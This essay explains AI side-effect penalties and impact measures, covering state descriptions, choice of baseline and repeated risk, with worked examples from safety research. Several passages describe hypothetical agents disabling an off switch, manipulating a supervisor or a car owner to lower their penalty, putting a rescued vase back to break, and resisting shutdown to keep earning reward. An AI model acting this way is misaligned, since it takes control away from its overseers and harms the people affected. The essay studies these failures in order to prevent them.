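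$$R_\delta(x;y) = \max_\pi \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-\gamma_r)\,\gamma_r^k\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-\delta(X_k,\,y)}\right],$$

where $X_k$ is the state that the agent is in after following policy $\pi$ for $k$ steps from $x$. At every step the agent earns $e^{-\delta}$, which is 1 at the target itself, about 0.37 at a distance of 1, and about 0.007 at a distance of 5. The factor $(1-\gamma_r)$ keeps the total between 0 and 1. An undiscounted version takes the highest value of $e^{-\delta}$ that the agent can expect in the long run.

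Krakovna and colleagues prove that exact reachability is the special case where the distance is 0 between identical states and infinite between any others. With this distance, the agent earns nothing until it reaches the target, so a robot that takes 20 steps to get there and then stays gets $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82, as before.

The new measure can make the breakage visible even with the molecular description. Suppose the distance between two states is 5 if the vase is whole in one and broken in the other, plus 0.01 if the air is different. The robot can act for as long as it likes, and its position doesn't matter because it can always match the target's. It cannot hold the air in any particular arrangement, even if it starts from the baseline, so the most it can get in the long run is $e^{-0.01}$, or about 0.99. Stepping away from the ledge doesn't change that figure for any target, so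 the penalty is 0. After breaking the vase, the robot gets at most $e^{-5.01}$, about 0.007, for any target in which the vase is whole. If the vase is whole in half of the targets, the average loss is about 0.49, close to the 1/2 that the description without air gave.

But if we swap the two numbers, so that the air counts for 5 and the vase for 0.01, the penalty for breaking the vase falls to about 0.00003, even though the formula and the room are the same. The designer now has to decide how much each variable counts instead of which variables to include, and a distance that sounds neutral can easily give the wrong weights. For instance, counting displaced molecules would make opening a window a larger change than cracking a vase.

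In the same paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested a simple distance penalty that did not use reachability. It measured how far the coordinates of the agent and the box in the Box environment differed from the baseline. Pushing the box one square down into the corner changed the coordinates as much as pushing it one square to the right, so the penalty did not favour the recoverable position. The agent failed to learn the safe route at every weight they tried, and using only the box's coordinates gave similar results. Relative reachability can distinguish the two positions from those coordinates alone, because it takes into account where the box can go next. It can therefore detect differences in a plain description that a direct comparison misses, but the designer still has to decide whether the air matters.

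### Armstrong's bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong has argued that no physical fact settles what matters here. In his example from *Reversible changes* (2019), a robot can reach its destination fastest by running through a shallow pool and kicking a bucket of water into it on the way. The bucket water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water.

Armstrong observes that whether the kick is reversible depends on what people care about. If they care only about having roughly that much water, the robot can undo the kick by dipping the bucket into the pool. Restoring the balance of salts would take a great deal of work, and restoring the same molecules is impossible. He says nearly all actions are irreversible in this last sense, so when people call an action reversible, they mean they can get back to a situation similar enough that they don't care about the difference.

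What counts as similar enough can depend on the water's use or history, even when the water itself is the same. It might be ordinary water, water carefully balanced for an industrial process, or water from the last bath a beloved husband took before he died. The robot can't avoid the problem by always walking round the bucket, because almost any action might do great and lasting harm according to some utility function, and an agent that avoided every such action would do nothing. Armstrong concludes that a measure of low impact has to include some part of human preferences, because only they distinguish the buckets the robot must not kick from those it may or should.

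This argument is consistent with the calculation about the air. A measure that treats every difference between states as one that might matter penalizes all actions equally. Avoiding this by ignoring some differences requires a judgment about what people value.

Krakovna answered in the comments that designers can set the penalty weight $\beta$ according to what is at stake. If the robot is on its way to put out a fire at the other end of the pool, a low weight lets it kick the bucket. But changing the weight doesn't distinguish the three kinds of water when the task is the same. The same $\beta$ multiplies the same deviation, so the robot kicks either all three buckets or none. To distinguish them, Krakovna suggested weighting the states themselves. She added that an impact measure can depend on human values and still be useful, as long as it needs less information about them than it would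 take to learn everything people want.

Armstrong agreed completely. He had claimed that low impact requires some human preferences but not all of them, since people with very different values can still agree on what counts as a small change. By 2021 Krakovna was saying on AXRP that a measure both useful and independent of values is probably impossible, a point she credited to the researcher Rohin Shah. She tentatively suggested that a separate impact penalty is still worth having, even if designers have to supply preferences anyway, because people could inspect it more easily than a single learned reward that covers everything.

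Another commenter, Michael Cohen, thought that a measure might solve much of the problem without using any preferences. He suggested attainable utility, which measures how well the agent could satisfy a range of auxiliary reward functions. He argued that most such functions don't depend on particular atoms. If the robot kicks the bucket over and then mixes water with the same salts, it can pursue those goals about as well as before, minus the resources it used for the mixing. The penalty would then be larger for a mixture that takes more resources to replace and smaller for one with few uses, which agrees with what people would say. Cohen was very unsure that attainable utility works this neatly. Even if it does, the husband's bathwater is easy to imitate and has almost no use, so losing it would get a low penalty when its owner would want a very high one.

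In another comment, Donald Hobson offered what he called a rough sketch of how to define the important differences by their consequences. Some quantities help predict what will happen, such as the total energy of a system or the average speed of the sand in a shaken box. Others are useless for prediction a second later, such as a number scrambled from the positions of all the atoms. Hobson suggested counting an action as reversible if the robot could afterwards return all the useful quantities to roughly what they would have been if it had done nothing. If the bucket will go into a nuclear reactor that explodes when the salts are wrong, the explosion would change those quantities, so the robot must leave the bucket alone. This separates the industrial water from the ordinary water without referring to anyone's wishes. Armstrong replied that people's idea of "the same" still varies too much.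 Somebody who needs any liquid would accept purple-tinted alcohol in the bucket, while the widow would accept no change.

Alexander Turner, who developed attainable utility, rejected the framing. He wrote that his measure had never aimed to infer from the state of the world what leaves people minimally affected. He argued that the robot would walk around the bucket anyway, because kicking it disturbs most of the attainable utilities, and he saw no real risk in the robot sparing a bucket it could have kicked. Armstrong agreed about the pool, but not about tasks that require the equivalent of kicking the bucket. Turner's concern was that the agent should not take away people's power to get it to do what they want. He stated his objection to state-based measures in the title of an essay that October, *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019).

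Krakovna replied to Turner that if nobody uses human preferences to choose the auxiliary reward functions, the measure can still give the same penalty whether a bucket is precious or worthless. Turner called this a cogent summary and said that they really disagreed about what an impact measure needs to do. A measure meant to stop an agent from seizing control may not have to account for things like bathwater, but one meant to protect vases has to account for which objects people would miss.

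### Chaotic weather

The real atmosphere behaves somewhat like the invented air in the example above. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised the difficulty with Krakovna using the example of a butterfly, whose wing flap may change the weather all over the Earth a year later. That probably shouldn't count as a side effect, but an AI system deliberately steering a hurricane into an important city certainly should, even though both leave the atmosphere in a completely different state.

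In a related test case, an AI system is given the task of cooling a data centre. It can do nothing, cool the building normally, or cause an ice age, which is more efficient. Normal cooling and the ice age both eventually move practically every air molecule on the planet from where it would otherwise have been, so they get the same penalty if states are described in terms of molecules. A description that uses average temperatures over large regions distinguishes them.

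Averages are not enough in a second version, where ordinary cooling shifts the paths of hurricanes so that some hit empty coasts and others never form. The harmful alternative is to send hurricanes into industrial countries, which then emit less of the greenhouse gas that warms the planet and the data centre. The total number of hurricanes is the same either way, so the state description has to include where they land to distinguish the two cases. Ordinary cooling also changes where hurricanes land, but in the harmful case they land where people live.

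Lindner and colleagues discuss coarse features as a remedy for chaos and find two limits. First, the world is still just as sensitive to small disturbances, which can show up in coarse variables such as the weather on a given day. Second, a more advanced system may do better by changing its own features, and its designers would then no longer control how coarse they are. Restricting what the agent can predict would reduce the problem, but the agent has to foresee bad consequences to avoid them.

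They find more promise in Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of single outcomes. Suppose a city has a 1% chance of a hurricane this year whether or not a robot moves about in a laboratory. The robot's movements may decide whether there is a hurricane, but they leave the chance at 1%, so the measure does not penalize them. A system that can steer a storm raises the chance to nearly 100% and incurs a penalty. Hobson had proposed much the same for the robot with the bucket. It may move freely, since it is as likely to stop a hurricane as to start one, but it must not twitch its elbow in a way it has worked out will cause one.

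As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that had put this into practice. The 1% also depends on the agent's ignorance. If an agent could predict the weather perfectly, every movement would turn the chance into 0 or 1, and the comparison would again find a large effect in every action. Krakovna said on AXRP that she did not know how a penalty should treat such effects. If the penalty ignores them, the agent has an incentive to use them, for example by serving a voter apricots because that breakfast will change his vote. If the penalty counts them, it creates other strange incentives. She suspected that an agent whose reasons people can follow would have less opportunity to exploit such effects, but she had no worked-out method.

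### Lists, questions and tidy rooms

A useful description needs some information about what people value, and several researchers have looked for easy ways to get it. One is to list the changes that an agent may make. In Turner's 2018 proposal, *Worrying about the Vase: Whitelisting*, the agent divides what it knows of the world into objects and keeps a probability for each class an object might belong to. If an action changes those probabilities in a way that the list does not permit, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the change.

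Suppose the list permits an egg to become an omelette but doesn't include a vase becoming shards. A robot that goes from being 95% sure an object is a vase to being 95% sure it is a heap of shards receives nearly the full penalty. It receives no penalty for painting the vase red or swapping it for a copy, because the kind of object hasn't changed. The list covers only kinds of object, so it works well when people care about kinds but badly when they care about one particular vase. It also misses harm that leaves the kind unchanged, such as a robot putting a book on a shelf its owner can't reach.

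An incomplete list of permitted changes is safer than an incomplete list of forbidden ones, because an omission makes the agent too cautious instead of letting it do something the designers meant to forbid. But this caution can extend beyond the agent's own actions. A commenter on Turner's post objected that the penalty makes an agent try to limit change everywhere, including changes that other people make, and that adding it to a well-behaved agent would therefore make that agent worse.

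Designers can also let the agent ask which features of its environment it may change. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) in which the agent asks a human overseer and chooses the most informative questions. In the room with the carpet, a robot might ask whether it may mark the carpet or break the vase, but it would have no reason to ask about a lamp that isn't near any of its routes. The answers provide the information that Krakovna's rule needs, but only for features that the agent can already distinguish. If "original or copy" is not among its features, it can't ask about that. Lindner and colleagues also suggest that a high impact penalty could prompt the agent to ask its designer for feedback instead of simply lowering its reward.

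Shah and colleagues (2019) found that the state in which people leave a room is evidence of what they want, so an agent can learn about their preferences without asking them. If a vase is still whole in the middle of a floor that people cross every day, they have presumably been walking round it. Krakovna was referring to this kind of inference when she told Armstrong that putting preferences into an impact measure need not require human input. In the same discussion, Cohen proposed looking for high-level features that people's behaviour seems to optimise in some simple way, and penalising irreversible changes to them.

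The evidence that people care about an object is strongest when keeping it intact took effort. An unbroken vase on a busy floor suggests that people care about it, but one in a locked cupboard may be unbroken only because nobody has opened the cupboard. Armstrong's bucket falls somewhere between these cases. If the widow keeps it sealed in her bedroom, an observant robot might guess that the water is special, but if she has put it down beside a pool, nothing in the scene distinguishes it from any other bucket.

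### Damage out of sight

All of this assumes that the agent knows what state it is in. A real robot may not, because its cameras point one way at a time. Researchers model this with a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state but may not reveal it. A state description that includes the condition of the vase is then of no use if the agent never finds out that the vase is broken.

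Learning doesn't solve this in general. The essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers the obvious approach to rewarding an agent for things it can't perceive, which is to make the reward a function of the hidden state. It reports that this setting is in general unlearnable, even under assumptions that rule out traps (mistakes from which the agent can't recover).

Suppose a vase stands behind one of two curtains, and a robot has to brush past one of them but can neither see nor hear what happens behind it. If the robot chooses the left curtain with probability $p$, it breaks the vase with probability $p$ when the vase is on the left and $1-p$ when it is on the right. For at least one of these positions, the probability of breaking the vase is at least 1/2. Practising in more such rooms would not help, because the robot would make the same observations whether or not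 it broke anything. It needs information from elsewhere, such as a report from a person who looks behind the curtain.

Goals defined over observations don't require knowledge of the hidden state. Turner told Armstrong that attainable utility uses such goals in partially observable environments, in the form of reward functions over sensory inputs. A broken vase affects these rewards only if the breakage changes what the agent could later perceive. If the robot could draw the curtain back, breaking the vase removes its chance of seeing a whole one, so the penalty can be above zero. The penalty is zero if the robot could never look behind the curtain.

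Ignorance has a similar effect even when nothing is hidden. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent still learning about its environment would not be penalized for cutting off states it does not know about, so side effects would still happen during training. A robot that has never encountered a vase may well break the first one before it knows of any states in which the vase is whole.

One advantage of limited senses is that an agent that can't perceive air molecules has no reason to treat their positions as different states. A robot with roughly human senses would overlook what people overlook, but that includes some things that harm them, such as an odourless poisonous gas. The robot could fill a room with the gas without penalty. A gas sensor would make that damage visible, but it would also pick up every harmless change in the air, so the designers would again have to say which of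 its readings matter.

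## What the loss is compared with

A vase can break without the agent causing it. Including the vase's condition in the state description lets a penalty reflect the breakage, but doesn't show whether the agent caused it. Impact measures therefore compare the current state with a baseline state $s'_t$. If the vase is also broken in the baseline, the agent receives no penalty for it. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines: the state the agent started in, the state that would hold now if it had done nothing since then, and the state that would hold now if it had skipped only its last action.

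### Sushi on a conveyor belt

The starting-state baseline keeps $s'_t = s_0$ for the whole episode. It works well as long as only the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues built a small world where a restaurant conveyor belt also changes it, carrying a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions. A customer eats the sushi if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it needs the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or knocks it off the belt on the way.

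Eating sushi is irreversible. If we ignore positions, the restaurant has two states, eaten and uneaten. Once the customer has eaten, the agent can reach only one of them. With undiscounted relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, the agent is penalized $\beta/2$ at every step after the meal, but it gets no penalty if it takes the dish away first. Both routes give a reward of 50 in the same time, so even a tiny $\beta$ makes the agent take the dish.

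The experiments support this. On a scale where 1 is optimal, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with this baseline. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it had no reason to touch the dish and usually didn't.

This behaviour is called interference, and in their 2020 paper Krakovna and colleagues define it formally. They set the task reward to zero and look at what the penalty alone makes the agent do. Let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under the penalty alone, and let $\pi'$ be the baseline policy, such as always taking the no-op. The agent has an incentive to interfere if, for some policy $\pi$,

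$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

An agent without a task should stay where it is, but in the restaurant example the starting-state baseline gives it an incentive to take the customer's food.

The unreachability penalty did not cause interference in this experiment, but only because it was at its maximum of 1 at every step, whatever the agent did about the sushi. The belt moves the dish away from its first square, and knocking the dish off the belt doesn't put it back there, so the agent can't reach the starting state on either route. Krakovna said on AXRP that this is an artefact of the gridworld, and that one would expect the penalty to cause interference. If the agent could carry the dish back to the start of the belt, taking it from the customer would keep the starting state reachable and avoid the penalty.

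This tendency is also called clinginess. Daniel Filan's *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* includes a domestic example, in which a robot should keep folding laundry while its owner eats sushi in the next room. But if designers don't hold an agent responsible for anything people do, it may get people to do its damage for it. Filan gives the example of an agent that could talk humans into building nanobots that eat the world. An agent held responsible for all side effects also has a reason to manipulate people. In another of Filan's cases, an AI system works out that its supervisor will probably ask tomorrow for something drastic, such as an ice age, so it manipulates the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch instead. Filan knew of no published method that would lead to the nanobots, but he thought that every published method, in its default form, would fail the supervisor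 case.

### A rescued vase goes back on the belt

The inaction baseline, written $s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the world would now be in if the agent had taken the no-op at every step since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it. In the restaurant experiments, the agent scored close to the optimum with every penalty that used this baseline. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in deterministic worlds, a reward with the same incentives as relative reachability never favours interference when it uses this baseline. An idle agent is always in the baseline state, so its penalty is zero, and no other policy can have a lower one.

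The comparison is harder when events depend on chance. Suppose a person comes into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not stop the person when this happens, or break the vase itself when it doesn't. If designers average over both possibilities, the baseline contains an intact vase with probability 0.9. When the person does knock it over, the agent is then penalized for 90% of the loss, which gives it a reason to intervene. Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing the agent with what was going to happen in that particular case, by fixing the random seed, the number from which a simulator generates all its chance events. They don't know how to do this outside simulators.

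The inaction baseline has a worse problem when the agent's job is to prevent a loss. In a second world with a conveyor belt, Krakovna and colleagues give the agent a reward of 50 for taking a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so an agent that rescues it is in a different state from the baseline and may keep being penalized for the difference until the 20-step episode ends. With several of the penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Undoing one's own effects to return to the baseline is called offsetting.

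Whether the agent puts the vase back depends on whether it is penalized at all for having rescued it. Suppose that it could break the vase and return to its first square in four steps. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the baseline state has a reachability of $0.99^4$, or about 0.96, so the discounted unreachability penalty is about $0.04\beta$ per step. That is small, but the agent has already received its reward of 50 and loses nothing by putting the vase back. Without discounting, the reachability is 1 and the penalty is 0, so there is nothing to offset. Undiscounted relative reachability also gives no penalty, provided it is truncated to count only losses, because an agent with a whole vase can reach every state that an agent with a broken one can reach, and more.

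An absolute penalty, which counts gains in reachability as well as losses, always applies to the rescue. If we consider only the vase's condition, the penalty for rescuing it is 1/2, the same as it would have been for breaking it.

Truncation has its own drawback. Krakovna and colleagues found it in a world where an off switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal, unless the agent disables the switch. The table gives the results of both experiments with the inaction baseline.

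| Penalty | Rescued vase | Off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Puts it back | Leaves it on |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Keeps it safe | Leaves it on |
| Relative reachability, discounted, truncated | Puts it back | Disables it |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, truncated | Keeps it safe | Disables it |
| Relative reachability, absolute | Puts it back | Leaves it on |
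| Attainable utility, truncated | Mixed results | Disables it |
| Attainable utility, absolute | Puts it back | Leaves it on |

A likely reason is that an agent that stays on can reach more than one that has stopped, and a truncated penalty ignores gains. The only penalty that behaves well in both columns is undiscounted unreachability, which charges the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. (The mixed results for attainable utility are probably due to the learning process not having settled.)

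Removing the discount and truncating the penalty also helps only when the rescue is reversible. In another of Filan's test cases, an AI system has to paint a car pink. The owner will then notice the colour and post about it online, which changes many computers and people's memories in ways that are hard to undo. None of this happens in the inaction world, so the system can reduce its penalty by tricking the owner into not noticing. The incentive remains with an undiscounted, truncated penalty, because the system could never make the owner unaware of the colour again.

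### One charge for each action

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, written $s_t^{(t-1)}$, which is the state that would hold now if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then taken the no-op. Once the agent has lifted the vase off the belt, the next baseline already contains a vase that is off the belt. The agent is penalized for each change only once, when it earns any reward for it, so putting the vase back doesn't reduce the penalty. All the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested with this baseline did well on both the sushi and vase tasks. More recently, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it so that the agent is penalized once for each effect and not at all for idleness.

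The simple version does not penalize delayed damage. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Just after the action, the vase is whole in both the current state and the baseline. When it breaks, it also breaks in the baseline, because the agent's last action made no difference to it. The penalty is zero at both times. The agent could likewise drop a vase from a tall building without penalty.

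Krakovna and colleagues fix this with inaction rollouts, which are simulations of what follows if the agent does nothing from now on. They run one from the current state and one from the baseline state, and compare the two futures. For relative reachability, the penalty becomes

$$d_{SRR}(s_t;\, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(RV_s(s'_t) - RV_s(s_t),\ 0\big),$$

$$RV_s(\tilde{s}_t) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, R\big(\tilde{s}^{(t)}_{t+k};\, s\big).$$

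Here $\tilde{s}_t$ is either of the two starting points, and $\tilde{s}^{(t)}_{t+k}$ is the state $k$ steps later if the agent stays idle from time $t$. The rollout value $RV_s$ averages how reachable state $s$ is along that future, with more weight on earlier steps.

If we again consider only the vase's condition, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and undiscounted reachability, the penalty for a vase that breaks after two steps is about 0.49, almost the same as the 0.5 for breaking it immediately. In the rollout from the current state, a whole vase is reachable only at $k=0$ and $k=1$, so its rollout value is $(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma)$, or about 0.02. In the rollout from the baseline, the vase never gets onto the belt, and the value is 1. A broken vase is reachable throughout both rollouts, so the penalty is about $0.98/2 = 0.49$. In general, the penalty for a breakage $n$ steps away is $\gamma^n/2$, which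 falls to about 0.18 after a hundred steps and 0.003 after five hundred, so an agent can still do slow damage and incur little penalty. Turner and colleagues instead compare the two futures at a single later moment, which is simpler to compute but misses anything that happens after that moment.

Lindner and colleagues object to evaluating each action with a rollout in which the agent never acts again. An agent that jumps can't land properly in such a simulation, so the measure penalizes it for a fall it would have avoided. They suggest simulating what the agent plans to do next instead.

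### Doors, power plants and winding roads

Rollouts penalize the agent for delayed damage when it sets that damage in motion, which leaves it no reason to prevent the damage afterwards. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this when the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized then. Once the agent is outside with the door open, the baseline of doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the agent receives no further penalty for walking away.

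Closing the door would save the vase, but it would not remove the penalty already given for it. The agent therefore receives the same penalty for the vase whether or not it closes the door, and closing it takes an extra step. No value of the weight $\beta$ makes the agent close the door. A high enough value only keeps the agent at home, although it could have gone shopping without breaking anything. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a house whose door was never opened, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it.

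Filan's test cases include an earlier version with higher stakes, from the researcher Adam Gleave. An AI system has nearly finished building a nuclear power plant. The plant will soon start running, but it has no safety features yet, and without them it will release dangerous radiation. Under the stepwise baseline, the radiation is now what happens by default, so the system incurs no penalty for leaving the plant as it is. If the system had built the safety features first, doing nothing would never have led to a leak, and the system would never have been penalized for one. The penalty thus depends on the order of the work, even when the finished plants are identical. Filan adds that a system with this flaw would generally not prevent harm from its own past actions if it learned of that harm only later.

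In both of these cases the agent created the danger, but danger can also be part of the task. Krakovna and colleagues consider an agent driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, the result is compared with a wreck, so the spill incurs no penalty. Rollouts barely help, because the futures with and without the spill end in the same wreck. If the crash is two steps away and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the two futures differ only during those steps, and the penalty for the spill is about 2% of its usual size.

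A baseline in which the car follows the road would solve this, but "follow the road" makes sense only for driving, and a general penalty is meant to avoid separate rules for each task. Starting the inaction earlier doesn't always help either. An agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving, Lindner and colleagues note, and then even inaction from the start leads to a crash. They conclude that a baseline should be a safe policy, and that nobody can use these penalties for continuous control until someone finds one. Krakovna and colleagues instead want the baseline to describe what happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent isn't penalized for what it didn't cause. The spilled coffee is a difficulty for that view, because the agent did cause the spill, and the crash in the baseline never happened.

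### Krakovna's change of mind

The stepwise relative reachability paper treated offsetting as a fault and judged the stepwise baseline the best choice because it prevented offsetting. By 2020, Krakovna had decided that some offsetting is good. For example, designers want the agent to close the door after opening it, which offsets the opening. The 2020 paper recommends running the baseline from the start of the episode, and Krakovna repeated on AXRP that she no longer thought the stepwise version was a good idea.

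The choice of baseline involves a trade-off. If the baseline updates as the agent acts, the agent won't undo its task, but it won't clean up after itself either. If the baseline is always the world in which the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to clean up, but it may also put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish effects the agent should undo from those it should leave by whether the effect is part of the objective. The agent opens the door only to get to the store, so it should undo the effects of opening it. The purpose of the rescue is to keep the vase whole, so the agent should leave it that way.

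The impact penalty can't make that distinction, so Krakovna and colleagues use the task reward to make it. Designers would reward the agent at every step at which the vase is intact, rather than once for lifting it. With a reward of 1 per step and the discounted penalty of about $0.04\beta$ from the earlier example, keeping the vase is worthwhile for any $\beta$ below about 25. Krakovna told Filan that the original reward was poorly designed anyway. In her first version of the environment, the agent kept moving the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward again. To stop this, she had to arrange the belt so that a returned vase was always out of the agent's reach.

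Lindner and colleagues have three objections to this solution. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of the states it is rewarded for. Second, many tasks have no final state to reward, because the agent earns its reward gradually. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes its task has a reason to resist being switched off. The last objection is awkward for a safety measure, particularly since the truncated penalties in the off-switch experiment already had that fault with the same baseline.

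On AXRP, Filan raised the further difficulty that people would want an AI system to cure cancer because of everything the cured patients would go on to do, and no designer can list all of that in a reward function. Krakovna agreed that this would be hard and suggested restarting the baseline once the agent completes its task. The cure and its benefits would then become the new default, but the agent would still have to clean up any mess it made before that point. She called this "a bit hacky" and said she had no good answer. Restarting the baseline also requires a clear moment of completion. If the power plant counts as complete when it starts producing electricity, the missing safety features become part of the default again.

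Lindner and colleagues would instead protect every effect that follows from the goal and let the agent offset the rest. To tell these effects apart, designers need a causal graph, which is a diagram of which events cause which others. The whole vase and the cured patients follow from their goals, but the open door does not follow from reaching the store, so the agent could close it. Someone still has to supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without a distinct goal state as an open problem.

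### Who does nothing, and how

Both inaction baselines depend on a no-op. In their first experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of what the no-op would do in every state. In 2020 they had the agent learn this from the no-ops it had tried, and assume that a no-op changes nothing in states where it had not tried one. The results were similar in their small test environments. But the assumption is wrong in states where things change when the agent does nothing. For example, an agent that had never let go of the wheel on a winding road would wrongly predict that doing so has no effect.

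When an environment has no built-in no-op action, it can be unclear what doing nothing means. A robot arm holding a vase might keep its grip or cut the power to its motors, and the vase survives only if the arm keeps its grip. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this choice by comparing with a world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. Lindner and colleagues note that this is a different baseline from doing nothing, because an agent can affect its surroundings just by being present. For example, a customer might leave a restaurant on seeing an idle robot in it. Krakovna and colleagues add that "never turned on" is hard to express as a policy in an environment without a built-in no-op.

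Some recent proposals set the default by agreement. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which treats the side effects of software agents as risks to insure, lets a contract specify the default, or no-op. The contract also lists the things outside the agent that count, such as financial ledgers, databases and messages to other people. An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for any of these compared with the no-op, and if the agent can't freely and immediately reverse the change by itself, within agreed limits of time and cost. Sending an email counts, but the agent's private reasoning does not. The default is definite because people write it down for each deployment, but harm to anything they leave off the list doesn't count.

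Other proposals replace the idle agent with a person. In a 2021 blog post, Kosoy considered an agent that can hand any decision to a human, and used the expected performance of an agent that always does so as a reference. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) relates this to the no-op baselines, though it uses such reference values to judge how well an agent performs rather than to measure its impact. As an impact baseline, Kosoy's reference would handle the winding road case because a human would be steering, so spilled coffee would count as a loss.

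*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a similar comparison for an AI system that only gives advice. Its baseline is the person acting without the system, which researchers could in principle observe rather than imagine. But people who rely on advice get worse at managing without it, and after a few years, removing the system does not restore the ability they had. If designers updated the baseline to match the person's current ability, the lost skill would drop out of the comparison, as the broken vase does once the door is open. The paper keeps the original baseline fixed and leaves the drift for future work.

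## Why an agent may keep taking a risk with a permanent loss

An impact penalty for a permanent loss is finite, so the agent multiplies it by the probability of the loss, discounts it for delay, and compares the result with the reward for taking the risk. If the probability is small enough, the reward is larger and the agent takes the risk. The reward may still be larger each time the agent faces the same choice, until the loss happens.

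### One chance in a hundred on every trip

The following calculation is not from the papers, but it uses their penalised reward. A robot crosses a room over and over, without end. On each trip it can walk around a vase, or it can brush past and gain an extra $g = 0.1$ of reward. Brushing past breaks the vase with probability $p$. The loss $L$ is 1/2, which is the undiscounted relative reachability penalty if only the vase's condition counts. The penalty weight $\beta$ is 30, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 per trip. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the robot pays $\beta L = 15$ once, on the trip that breaks the vase. Compared with always walking around, always brushing past is worth

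$$\frac{g}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\beta L p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

The gain of 0.1 per trip adds up to 10. The fraction subtracted from this total is the expected penalty, summed over all the trips on which the vase might break.

If brushing past is certain to break the vase, the penalty of 15 exceeds the gain of 10, so the robot walks around. If $p$ is 0.01, the expected penalty is about 7.5, and brushing past is worth about 2.5 more than walking around. The robot faces the same choice on every trip while the vase is whole, so it brushes past every time. After 100 trips, the probability that the vase has broken is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

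The low probability mostly delays the penalty. A robot that never stops brushing past the vase will almost surely break it eventually and incur the full penalty of 15. On average this happens on the hundredth trip, and discounting cuts the expected penalty by about half.

A robot that made only one trip would walk around, because the expected penalty for one pass is 0.15 and the gain is 0.1. A robot with many trips ahead takes the shortcut because it carries no penalty once the vase is broken, and penalty-free use of it is worth 10. The shortcut is worth the risk for a single trip if $p$ is below about 0.7%, and for endless trips if $p$ is below about 2%. The permanence of the loss makes the robot less careful here, because the broken vase will not be replaced by another that it could be penalized for breaking.

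### Paying once or on every trip

With the inaction baseline, the robot compares the room with one in which it never moved, so it receives the penalty of 15 again on every trip after the vase breaks. These penalties add up to 1,500 from the moment of breakage. At $p = 0.01$, the expected total penalty for always brushing past the vase is about 754, so the robot walks around it. The table compares the two ways of applying the penalty, with the same weight of 30. The gain from the shortcut is 10 in every row.

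| Chance of breakage per trip | Expected cost, charged once | Expected cost, charged on every trip |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 15 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10 | 13.8 | 1,376 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.5 | 754 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 | 136 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.07 | 7.5 |

The recurring penalty deters the robot from taking much smaller risks with the vase. But if the chance of breaking it is below about 1 in 15,000, the robot brushes past under either baseline.

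Neither baseline discourages the shortcut after the breakage. With the recurring penalty, the robot receives 15 per trip whichever way it walks, so brushing past adds no further penalty. If other fragile objects stand along the same path, only the penalty for breaking those still discourages the shortcut, and with relative reachability each further breakage adds a smaller penalty than the one before.

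A recurring penalty can also add up to no more than a single one. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with inaction from the start, but they multiply the term for each step by $1-\gamma$, and the term for the last step by 1. They interpret the discount factor as the probability that the current task continues, so $1-\gamma$ is the probability that a new task begins at that step. The total penalty for a permanent loss of 1/2, discounted back to the moment of the loss, is then $\beta/2$ however long the episode lasts. At $\beta = 30$ the total is 15, the same as the single penalty, and the robot brushes past. Without this scaling, the total depends on how much time is left. In a 20-step episode, breaking a vase on the last step is penalized once instead of twenty times.

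### What a higher weight does to the omelette

Designers could raise $\beta$ until the risk stops paying. In the example with a single charge, the weight has to be above

$$\beta_{\min} = \frac{0.2}{p} + 19.8.$$

That is about 40 for a risk of 1 in 100, 220 for 1 in 1,000, and 2,020 for 1 in 10,000.

Suppose that the same robot can also break an egg to make an omelette worth 50, and that the egg's loss is also 1/2. The omelette is worth making only if $\beta$ is below 100. If the risk to the vase is 1 in 100, any weight between about 40 and 100 makes the robot avoid that risk and still make the omelette. No weight does both if the risk is below about 1 in 400, such as 1 in 1,000. A robot that takes a 1 in 400 risk on every trip has a 63% chance of breaking the vase within 400 trips.

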